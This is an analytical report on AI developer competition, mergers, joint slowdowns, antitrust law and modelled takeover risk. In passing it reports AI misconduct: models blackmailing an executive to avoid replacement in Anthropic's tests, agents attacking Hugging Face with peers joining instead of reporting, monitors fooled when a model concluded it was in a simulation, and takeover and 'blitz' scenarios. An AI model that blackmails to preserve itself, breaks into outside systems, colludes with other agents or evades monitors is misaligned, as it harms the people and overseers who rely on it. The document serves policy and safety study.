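Two models can give the same wrong answer because they learned from the same web pages, because the question is misleading, or because the answer key is wrong. Shared errors with these causes are not evidence of what either model would do with more power. Similarly, two lawyers who studied from the same textbook may misunderstand the same law and still work hard for opposing clients.

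A model that was hiding its goals would also have no reason to reveal them when answering a chemistry question. Whether two models make the same factual mistakes therefore doesn't establish whether they have the same goals. Knowing their goals would not be enough to tell whether they would cooperate, either. Two systems that each aimed to take control for itself would have similar goals but good reason to fight, whereas the two in *AI 2027* have different goals and make a deal.

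Tests of behaviour are more informative. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers gave 16 models from several developers control of email at an invented company. In one version, the model read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so the rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in normal use. But the results show that models from five competing companies can respond to the same pressure in the same harmful way.

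Each model acted alone, so this is still not evidence of a shared plan. To find out whether rivals' systems would check each other, researchers would have to give one company's model the chance to report misconduct by another company's model, and a reason not to. This would address the merger question much more directly than comparing the models' exam answers. OpenAI's agents had a similar chance to report their peers, and nearly all of those active during the attack joined in.

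### What rivals have found in each other's models

The main example of developers checking each other is from mid-2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. They published the results in August.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was at least as well aligned as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users do serious harm. It also found that models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail their operators in invented scenarios. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following rules that users tried to override. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy, which avoided many false answers but made them less useful. They also did worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting some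 attempts to bypass their safety training.

The exchange showed that competitors can find faults in each other's models and publish them. But it covered only models already available to the public, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the results came out. The company that builds a model also decides whether a rival can test it before release. In 2026, the two companies discussed repeating the exchange. A new round would be a much stronger check if it included unreleased models, since an unreleased model drove most of the attack on Hugging Face.

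Rivals have also helped indirectly. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to discover its own incidents within days, and Anthropic has since built tests based partly on the attack on Hugging Face. Each company can learn from the other's failures if the other makes them public. This does not show that a rival's AI could stop a misaligned system during an attack. No frontier developer stopped an attack for another in the incidents of 2026, although the attacks were not aimed at rivals and ended before most people knew about them.

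### Could a merged company check itself?

Supporters of a merger could argue that separate teams inside one company would check each other better than competitors do. The teams could test each other's unreleased models, read each other's training records and share what they found without worrying about trade secrets. Because OpenAI and Anthropic were competitors, Anthropic's testers had no access to OpenAI's research model, but they might have examined it before July if the companies had merged.

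OpenAI's staff had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet weeks before the attack, but they let the tests continue or restarted them, so access was not the main problem there. A second team would have helped only if it had the authority to stop the tests. The merged company's leaders could also overrule that team, which they could not do to a competitor.

Separate teams would also need separate tools. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million records for signs of misconduct by Claude. It also found that some of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that it was in a simulation. A merged company could use GPT to check Claude and Claude to check GPT, which might catch more misconduct if the two kept making different mistakes. To keep this advantage, it would have to continue training both families of models,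 whereas Google built a single family after merging its two AI teams.

A merged company would also have less reason to publish what its teams found. Google kept its incidents private for weeks even though it had competitors, and a merged company could do the same with anything either team discovered. Outside reviewers could make up for some of this. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues more than a thousand unredacted records, and they disagreed with the company on one important point. OpenAI said the agents attacked Hugging Face to find solutions to the test, but the reviewers think the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked.

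But the reviewers had only six days, and did not examine the earlier incidents or OpenAI's response. OpenAI could remove confidential information from what the reviewers published, although they were free to say whether anything important was missing. They relied on unusually high usage limits from OpenAI, apparently for its own models, to analyse so many records. If all the leading developers merged, future reviewers might have no equally capable model from another developer to use.

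A government that approved a merger could require the merged company to keep two model families, give each team the power to halt the other's tests, and let outside reviewers publish without permission. The company would have to pay to train two frontier models, and would probably ask to drop one as the cost rose. A separate competitor trains its own model without being required to, because it needs one to sell.

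## Slowing down together without merging

Instead of merging, frontier developers could accept a common limit on how fast each may advance. In 2026, leaders of four top developers publicly supported slowing down, and six companies signed a safety accord at the White House. By early December, however, they had not announced a joint limit.

### From a conditional offer to the White House Accord

By June, Anthropic had made a conditional offer to slow down. The offer appeared in an essay by its Anthropic Institute on recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI designs its own successors without human help. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes the essay's main commitment: "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", if Anthropic's leading rivals verifiably did the same.

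Anthropic did not offer to pause first, arguing that a lone pause would only change which company was in front and could leave everyone less safe if the least careful developers caught up. It wanted several well-funded developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and be able to confirm that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. None of this was in place in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked all AI developers to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused.

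In July 2026 a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. More than 1,300 computer scientists had signed it by late September, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

Anthropic's chief executive then called for a slowdown himself in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

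Felstead thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He cites a finding by METR that the length of software tasks AI can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, a one-year delay would postpone an eightfold increase in task length.

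Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
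3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

*Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that Altman agreed within hours and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, also supported the idea. Two days after the essay, President Trump called its premise a "sick conspiracy". He had already argued that slowing down would help China.

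OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also held talks on coordination and planned a body to set common standards. On 29 September, they joined Meta, xAI and Nvidia in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the term Trump now uses for AI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether they break into outside systems. A separate internal team checks whether the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

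None of these layers limits how fast a company may advance or sets a level of danger at which it must stop. The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though the signatories left open the possibility of putting its measures into law. Trump called it morally binding. According to Basu, Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

The Accord also does not provide the verification that Anthropic asked for in June. The auditors report to each company's own board, so a rival cannot use their findings to decide whether it is safe to slow down. No Chinese developer signed the Accord.

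By the end of November, developers had made the most progress on the first of Amodei's steps. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI had completed a first phase of assessments by four outside organisations. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible US law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and to pace frontier AI development more generally.

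| Effort | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's offer to slow or pause if rivals do | Still conditional, with no verified joint slowdown |
| Embedded evaluators | At work in Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | No joint speed limit announced, and the standards body still only planned |
| White House Accord | Signed, but voluntary and without a speed limit |
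| US law on the pace of development | An outline of five principles from Amodei |
| Coordination with China | A hotline between the two governments for reporting incidents |

In the November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He seems less willing to pause than Anthropic was in its June statement, although he still wants developers to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If alignment is much harder than Amodei thinks, a mild slowdown may not provide enough time.

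### When two rivals would slow down on their own

Anthropic's offer depends on whether self-interested companies would keep to a voluntary slowdown. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model this question with two firms, each of which can set its speed at any moment between 0 (a complete pause) and 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is its total past progress.

Safety also improves, at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, and sets the threshold of capability that people can handle safely. A disaster can happen only once either firm passes this threshold, but it can then happen at any time. In most versions of the model, the danger grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of safety. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profits rise with its own capability at a rate α and fall with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

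To race, both firms go at full speed for good. To pace, they advance together at the speed of safety, so their profits grow more slowly but they face no danger. With a constant chance of disaster above the threshold, both firms do better by pacing if:

yearly danger from racing ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by slowing down. In an invented example, α is 50% a year, β is 30% and g is half of full speed. Profits then grow by 20% a year with racing and 10% with pacing, so pacing is better if racing carries at least a 10% yearly risk of disaster. If safety improved at 80% of full speed, a 4% risk would be enough. Safety research therefore reduces the profit growth that companies lose by slowing down, as well as making AI safer.

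But firms that would both gain from pacing may still race. Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs in the level of danger. Below the lower cutoff, the firms race. Above the higher one, only pacing is stable. Between the two, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

Racing can persist because the danger depends on whichever firm is further ahead. If two firms are level and only one pauses, the world is no safer and the firm that paused earns less. Pacing, in which both firms slow down, can also persist because each sees the other's progress immediately. A firm that speeds up can't gain a lead because its rival speeds up too, and both end up in a race that leaves them worse off.

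The model also suggests that a merger would help most between the two cutoffs, where separate firms can get trapped in a race. A single owner that kept both firms level would pace there, because pacing would be more profitable. Below the lower cutoff, the owner would race anyway. Above the higher one, separate firms would not keep racing, so a merger would add less.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. In another version of the model, new capabilities stay inside the firm for a fixed time before they become visible and start to affect profits and danger. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. In the example, each month of secret racing puts the firm another half a month ahead, because the rival is still moving at half speed. If capabilities stay hidden for six months, the firm gains a three-month lead, which it can keep as long as both firms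 then race at full speed.

With the same numbers, a three-month lead makes the leader's profits about 8% higher than in a level race and the follower's about 12% lower. If cheating leads to a permanent race, it is worthwhile until the yearly danger exceeds about 11.5%, instead of 10%. If capabilities stay hidden for a year, that threshold rises to about 13%. Embedded evaluators could reduce this problem by reporting unreleased capabilities early, but only if rivals learned what the evaluators found.

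A pause also does not remove existing danger. If the leading firm is six months ahead of safety and safety improves at half speed, both firms would have to stop for a year before safety caught up, and a disaster could happen during that year.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know how dangerous racing is and that a disaster would be equally bad for both. Real executives disagree about the danger. In the example, a firm that believed the yearly risk was only 5% would prefer to race, even if its rival believed the risk was 15% and offered to slow down. The main version of the model also includes only two firms. A third firm that refused to slow down could undo the benefit for the others.

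### How competition law treats a merger and a pause

A merger and a joint pause both reduce competition, but US law treats them separately. The Clayton Act forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. Companies must report large deals before completing them, so that the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue to block them.

A merger between two of the three leading developers would probably look unlawful from the start. The 2023 merger guidelines from the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding the results. The agencies presume harm if a merger raises this number by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800. If the three companies had equal shares, a merger of two would raise it from about 3,330 to 5,560.

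The result depends on which companies count as competitors. With eight developers holding equal market shares, the same merger would raise the concentration index from 1,250 to about 1,560, below the level at which the agencies presume harm. Lawyers for the merging companies would therefore argue for a broad market definition, even if far fewer developers were close to building AGI.

A joint pause falls under section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, but they normally condemn agreements to limit output without hearing any justification. A joint pause resembles an agreement to limit output because competitors would agree to stop developing and releasing products.

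The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger.

| Form of pause | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
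| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger the pauses | Moderate, because one developer's failure still restricts the others |
| Developers agree with one another to pause | High, because a court may treat the pause as an illegal limit on output |
| A law requires all of them to pause | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Written commitments, checks and penalties would make a pause credible by helping rivals trust one another. They also make it legally riskier, because they help a plaintiff prove that competitors had an agreement.

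The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's paper avoid this difficulty because they make no agreement and each simply responds to what it sees the other do. US law generally allows companies to react to one another independently. A developer could announce its own speed, let outsiders check it, and speed up again if rivals did. But if it discussed those plans privately with competitors, a court might infer an agreement.

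Safety may not be a successful defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A court might view catastrophic AI risks differently, since they fall mostly on people who never bought the product. But a company that lost could owe three times the damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government did not.

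A merger would face a similar problem. In 1963 the Supreme Court blocked a bank merger, ruling that possible wider social or economic benefits could not justify the loss of competition. But if a merger went through, the new company could slow down both projects without an agreement with another company. The legal risk of a merger comes mostly before the deal closes, while an agreement to pause could expose its members to lawsuits for as long as it lasted.

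### Whether developers need an exemption

Congress could let developers make safety agreements without antitrust liability. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act is a partial model. Companies that register a joint research project under the act face ordinary rather than triple damages, and courts must weigh the project's benefits. The law does not cover most agreements that restrict a member's other research, so it would suit joint safety tests better than a joint pause.

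In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". They want the companies to hold structured safety talks until the federal government shows real leadership. Developers could already do much without an exemption, such as publishing safety research, reporting incidents and giving evaluators access. They could also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a specific plan, although its answer would not bind private plaintiffs or the states.

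This view is convincing for most kinds of safety cooperation, but less so for an agreement on when to stop. The best reply is that companies should not make such an agreement in private, and that Congress should impose the limit itself. Felstead calls a law requiring developers to stop at specified capability levels the cleanest solution, but the least likely in the near term. In the meantime, he suggests that the Justice Department and the FTC issue new guidance on when they would weigh a pause's benefits instead of condemning it automatically. The agencies have opened a public inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors.

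### The charge that a slowdown is a cartel

Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer that sells language models to businesses, has accused the leading companies of trying to form a cartel. The chair of the FTC has also been suspicious of their plans. These suspicions are reasonable because a slowdown could be very profitable. If three developers each earned $60 billion a year from customers and spent $50 billion on their next models, agreeing to halve that spending would raise each one's profit from $10 billion to $35 billion, which would give them a reason to agree even if AI were completely safe.

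Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Basu's account of the day of the Accord gives another reason to doubt self-policing. The New York Times reported that day that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began attacking outside systems.

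The companies can reply that a rule may be necessary even if they profit from it. Amodei made his proposal in public and asked for government involvement, which would be unusual for someone starting a cartel. However, an industry can also ask the government to protect it from competitors, so a public proposal could still be an attempt to limit competition.

The design of the limit would matter more than the companies' motives. Suppose the leading model scores 60 on a test and a smaller developer's scores 50. Letting each improve by five points a year would preserve the leader's advantage, but capping everyone at 60 until safety work caught up would let the smaller developer close the gap. The cap would work poorly as a cartel arrangement, because customers would soon have an equally good alternative. It would also put more developers at the frontier, and each could make a dangerous mistake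 when the limit rose.

A rule could still hurt smaller companies through its costs, since a $20 million audit is trivial for a company that spends tens of billions but not for one that spends $200 million. Cohere's complaint would be much weaker if the rule applied only above a high level of capability, did not cover prices, and smaller developers helped set it. Felstead also rejects a general exemption for AI companies, and wants narrow conditions that stop companies from using safety cooperation as cover for ordinary collusion.

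### Merging compared with slowing down together

Take three developers, two of which could merge. Alternatively, all three could accept a common limit.

| | Two of the three merge | All three slow down together |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the race | The two remaining companies can still race | All three slow down while the rule holds |
| Independent checks | Two boards and, eventually, perhaps two model families | Three boards and three model families |
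| Ease of cheating | The merged teams cannot easily race each other, but the remaining rival is free to speed up | Any of the three could train a model in secret |
| Ease of reversal | Very hard to undo | Easy to suspend or abandon |

A common rule slows the race more than a merger does, if developers obey it. Gan estimates that a rule that delays the end of the dangerous period by at most a year lowers the chance of catastrophe slightly more than going from three developers to two, and that a stricter rule lowers it much further. But a merged company can slow its own work without anyone else's consent. If the third developer refused every limit, a merger might be the only way for the other two to stop racing each other.

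A joint slowdown also leaves more organisations able to discover or resist a misaligned system than a merger would. Embedded evaluators would add another check. But if developers all relied on the same few evaluators, as they had relied on Irregular for tests, they could all miss the same hidden goal.

Cheating is the main weakness of a shared rule. Developers already keep their best models private for months, and a company might run a forbidden training project under another name. If evaluators had a 20% chance of detecting such a project each month, they would have about a 74% chance of detecting it within six months. That risk might deter a company that wants to keep its customers' trust, but perhaps not one that expects to reach AGI before anyone can punish it. A merger removes this problem only between the companies that merge.

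Companies can reverse a slowdown if it turns out to be unnecessary, or if a Chinese developer is about to overtake everyone. But this also weakens the promise, because each company knows that the others could leave just when stopping became expensive. A law could make leaving harder without making the arrangement permanent. Developers that slowed down under such a law could still merge later if the law failed. Splitting a dangerous merged company back into two working competitors would be very hard.

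## When losing one developer helps and when it harms

Losing a frontier developer may make the others more careful, but it also removes an AI system that might have stopped a misaligned one. Which effect is larger depends on how a takeover would happen. A short calculation made for this report illustrates this, using invented numbers, so its results are not forecasts.

### Three rules for when AI takes over

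Let n be the number of developers and q the chance that a developer's leading system is misaligned. Let c be the chance that a common cause, such as developers using the same training methods, makes the leading systems either all aligned or all misaligned. Otherwise, each system turns out aligned or misaligned independently of the others.

| Rule | AI takes over if | Risk of takeover |
|---|---|---|
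| Earliest system decides | The first system to become powerful enough is misaligned | q |
| All must fail | Every leading system is misaligned, since an aligned one would stop the rest | cq + (1 − c)qⁿ |
| One failure is enough | At least one leading system is misaligned | cq + (1 − c)(1 − (1 − q)ⁿ) |

The term cq covers the cases in which all systems share one outcome and that outcome is misalignment. In the remaining cases, qⁿ is the chance that every system is misaligned, and (1 − q)ⁿ the chance that every system is aligned. With a single developer, all three formulas reduce to q.

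Armstrong's model of the race, which Bova and colleagues also use, follows the earliest-system rule. Gan assumes that one failure is enough, because a catastrophe at any developer destroys what all of them have at stake. The argument that compares each project to a draw from an urn makes the same assumption. None of the economic models of the race uses the all-must-fail rule.

### A mild racing effect

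Suppose c is 0.5 and that competition makes developers slightly less careful. The chance that each system is misaligned is 22% with three developers, 20% with two and 18% with one.

With three developers, the shared-fate term is half of 22%, or 11%. If all three must fail, the independent cases add half of 0.22³, about 0.5%, for a total of 11.5%. If one failure is enough, the independent cases add half of 1 − 0.78³, about 26.3%, for a total of 37.3%.

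With two developers, the shared-fate term is 10%. If both must fail, the independent cases add 2% (half of 4%), for a total of 12%. If one failure is enough, they add 18% (half of 36%), for a total of 28%.

| Developers | Earliest system decides | All must fail | One failure is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 22% | 11.5% | 37.3% |
| Two | 20% | 12% | 28% |
| One | 18% | 18% | 18% |

Losing developers lowers the risk of takeover if the earliest system determines the outcome, and lowers it much more if one misaligned system is enough to cause a takeover. It raises the risk if a takeover requires every system to be misaligned. In that case, going from three developers to two adds only half a percentage point, because the third system matters only when the other two are both misaligned, while going from two to one adds six points, because no other system is left to stop the last one.

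### How much safer the merged developer must be

If a takeover requires every developer to fail, a merger of the last two helps only if the merged developer's chance of misalignment is below 12%, the risk the two had together. Each had a 20% chance on its own, so the merger has to cut that chance by more than 40%. The mild racing effect cuts it by only a tenth, to 18%.

Dividing the two-developer formula by q gives the general condition. A merger to one developer helps if:

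new q / old q < c + (1 − c) × old q

With these numbers, the right-hand side is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.6. This is also the chance that the second system is misaligned when the first one is. Half of the time the two systems must have the same outcome, so the second is misaligned too, and otherwise it has its usual 20% chance of misalignment. In the other 40% of cases, the second system is aligned and stops the first. The merger removes this protection, so it has to make misalignment at least 40% less likely to compensate.

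The test is easier to meet when a merger reduces three developers to two. Such a merger helps if it lowers q from 22% to below about 19.3%, a cut of about an eighth.

If one failure is enough for an AI takeover, a merger of the last two developers can reduce the risk even if it makes the survivor less careful, as long as the survivor's chance of misalignment stays below 28%.

Reality may lie between these two rules, with aligned systems stopping misaligned ones only some of the time. If they succeed in a share s of the cases where both kinds exist, the risk with two developers is 28% − 16% × s. This is lower than the 18% risk with a single developer if s is above 62.5%. Without a racing effect, s would only need to be above 50%.

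### A strong racing effect

Now suppose that competition matters much more, so that q is 30% with three developers, 20% with two and 10% with one.

| Developers | Earliest system decides | All must fail | One failure is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 30% | 16.4% | 47.9% |
| Two | 20% | 12% | 28% |
| One | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Consolidation now helps under every rule. Even if takeover requires all developers to fail, the single developer's 10% chance of failure is below the 12% break-even, so its extra care reduces the risk by more than the lost protection raises it.

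How much a merger reduces racing may also depend on how many developers remain. In one version of Gan's model, each developer separately adds to the risk of catastrophe. With three developers, each has about a 37% chance of causing one, and the combined risk is 75%. With two, each has about a 34% chance, and the combined risk is about 56%. Gan's formula implies that a single developer, with nobody to beat, would spend only 0.33% of its compute on capability research and have a risk of about 4%.

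| Developers | Chance that each causes a catastrophe | Risk if one failure is enough, as Gan assumes | Risk if all must fail, with c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 37% | 75% | 21% |
| Two | 34% | 56% | 23% |
| One | 4% | 4% | 4% |

If takeover requires every developer to fail, going from three developers to two slightly raises the risk, because the remaining two still race almost as hard. Going from two to one lowers it sharply, because the race ends. With a mild racing effect, by contrast, the last merger did the most harm. Someone could therefore consistently oppose a merger that leaves two developers but support one that leaves a single developer, though only if they expect a monopoly to be as patient as Gan's.

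The comparison probably understates the risk under the all-must-fail rule. The developers in Gan's model know that any failure would ruin everyone. Developers that expected a rival to contain their mistakes would have less reason to be careful, so they might be more likely to build misaligned AI.

### How alike the developers are

If c were 1, either all systems would fail or none would, so the three rules would give the same answer and the number of developers would matter only through its effect on racing. If c were 0, two developers with a 20% chance of failure each would face a 4% risk if all must fail and a 36% risk if one failure is enough. Similarity therefore increases the danger when all must fail, and reduces it when one failure is enough because there are fewer separate chances of failure.

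With a mild racing effect, the merger from two developers to one helps under the all-must-fail rule only if c is above 87.5%.

Nuclear engineers face the same problem with backup equipment. The US nuclear regulator gives an example of three emergency diesel generators, any one of which is enough. Each has about a 2.7% chance of failing. If they failed independently, all three would fail about once in 52,000 times. With the handbook's estimates for shared causes, the figure is about once in 8,100, although fewer than 2% of failures involve more than one generator. The backups still help a lot, but even this small correlation makes a joint failure more than six times as likely. The value of 0.5 for c represents a much stronger correlation.

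The NRC also warns that buying from different manufacturers doesn't guarantee different designs. The same may be true of AI systems. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), researchers used five coding agents and 23 models to produce 48 versions of a program, and many versions failed in the same ways.

A merged company could try to replace the lost protection by using several alignment techniques. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines this approach by checking seven techniques against seven ways they could fail. Extra techniques help only if they don't all fail under the same conditions, so a single developer has its own version of c.

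Similarity may also make developers race harder. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that companies are more likely to release AI too early when their technologies are more alike. It also finds that companies sometimes hold back to learn from a rival's experience, so competition doesn't always speed up releases. If greater similarity raises c from 0.5 to 0.8 and q from 20% to 25%, two developers face a 21% risk even if a takeover requires both to fail. A single developer at 18% would then be safer, because a nearly identical competitor adds pressure to race but doesn't provide much of a check.

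### Which rule would apply

Whether one system or many take over does not settle which rule applies, because speed also matters. A very fast single-system takeover follows the earliest-system rule, because no rival has time to respond. If progress is slower and competitors soon catch up, a single system still has to overcome them, so the case is closer to the all-must-fail rule.

A single system could also attack before it is strong enough to be confident of winning. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes a "blitz", in which an AI attacks despite poor odds because it expects its developer to replace it within months. Aligned systems and governments might well defeat it, but if it could make a deadly enough virus, it might succeed whatever the other systems did. The post calls this the "single domain theorem", meaning that strong defences elsewhere do not help if the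 attacker wins in one area that is sufficient for takeover.

Many-system takeovers also differ in how many systems have to fail. In the takeover ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems make a deal, and the disaster happens because both are misaligned, which leaves no aligned system that matters. In the slowdown ending, one of the two is aligned, and people stay in control. A different many-system takeover might need only one failure. If several armies relied on AI from different developers, one misaligned system could provoke a war that forced the other armies to give their own systems more control.

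The law could also weaken the protection that rivals provide. The same post points out that an aligned AI has to obey the law, whereas a misaligned one can steal money and break into servers. A private company's AI could defend its own and its customers' computers, but might have no right to shut down a dangerous system on someone else's. An AI working for the police would have wider powers, but might have to wait until a crime had been committed and could act only within its own country. Defenders would have advantages too, such as legal access to money and help from the authorities, and the post concludes that the balance is uncertain.

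Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, is more pessimistic. He expects good AGIs to fail to defend against out-of-control ones in many scenarios, because attack is easier than defence, people do not trust the good systems enough to give them power, and the defenders lack resources. If he is right, the argument for keeping several developers is much weaker. A government relying on rival systems for protection would have to decide in advance what those systems would be allowed to do in an emergency.

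A merger can also change which rule applies, so two mergers that each reduce three developers to two can have opposite effects. Suppose three developers are close enough to resist one another, so a takeover requires all of them to fail and the risk is 11.5%. If the top two merge and pull far ahead, the outcome depends on the earliest system and the risk rises to 20%, a much larger increase than the half point in the first table. Suppose instead that the leader is already too far ahead for either rival to resist it, so the risk is 22%. If the second and third merge and become strong enough to challenge it, the risk falls to 12%.

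### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation leaves out gradual loss of control. If q were zero, the calculated risk would be zero under every rule, but people could still lose influence as companies and governments competed to automate their decisions.

It also leaves out misuse by people, so a single developer with an aligned system counts as a complete success even if its owners use the system to set up a dictatorship. Including misuse would make a monopoly look worse.

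Real developers are not equally careful. If one has a 10% chance of building a misaligned system and another has a 30% chance, the result of a merger depends on whose methods survive. That 20-point difference is ten times the two-point reduction from the mild racing effect. According to the NRC, standard models of shared equipment failure also assume that all the parts in a group are equally reliable.

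If a Chinese developer is close to the frontier, merging every American company still leaves two developers. If each has a 20% chance of misalignment, the risk of takeover is 12% if both must fail and 28% if one failure is enough. The Chinese developer could still offer some protection if the merged company fails, but it could also fail itself. The merger could also increase q in both countries if China reacts by racing harder.

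### An assist promise, a merger and a common rule

The table compares several choices that three developers could make, starting from the mild racing effect. It assumes that a moderate common rule reduces q to 18% and a strict one to 9%.

| Choice | Earliest system decides | All must fail | One failure is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three keep racing | 22% | 11.5% | 37.3% |
| One halts, and its existing system can still help defend against the others | 20% | 10.4% | 28% |
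| Two merge, or one gives its compute to another and closes its own project | 20% | 12% | 28% |
| All three merge | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| All three follow a moderate common rule | 18% | 9.3% | 31.4% |
| All three follow a strict common rule | 9% | 4.5% | 16.8% |

A halt can reduce the risk under every rule, because only two developers are still building more dangerous systems while three systems can resist a takeover. The 10.4% figure assumes that the halted developer's system is also 20% likely to be misaligned. The reduction in risk would not last, because the halted developer's system would eventually be too far behind to help. The risk would then be the same as with two developers.

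If OpenAI kept its promise to assist a rival by lending only safety staff, it could preserve the benefits of a halt and might reduce the rival's q further. If it also handed over its compute, the effect would be closer to a merger, and the rival might gain a large enough lead for the outcome to depend entirely on its system.

One developer's promise also has limited influence on the others. In Gan's main scenario, a developer that nearly stops its research reduces risk only 27% as much as the same limit would if it bound all three developers.

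A moderate common rule is the best of the milder options if the earliest system decides the outcome or if all systems must fail. If one failure is enough, it is worse than a merger of two developers, because it leaves three developers that could each fail. It would have to reduce q to below about 16% to beat that merger, and to below about 10% to beat a merger of all three. The strict rule in the table meets both conditions, so it is safer than every merger in all three cases.

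A common rule could also keep rivals close enough to check each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, developers sustain a slowdown by having the one that is behind go at full speed until it catches up, while the leader may pause and wait. A real rule that worked this way would make it less likely that one system got far enough ahead to decide everything.

The rule would have to limit speed as well as require safety work. When Gan raises every developer's safety spending from 5% to 25% of its compute, the developers respond by increasing capability research from 50% to 75%, using compute that had served customers. The risk still falls, but the faster capability research cancels part of the benefit.
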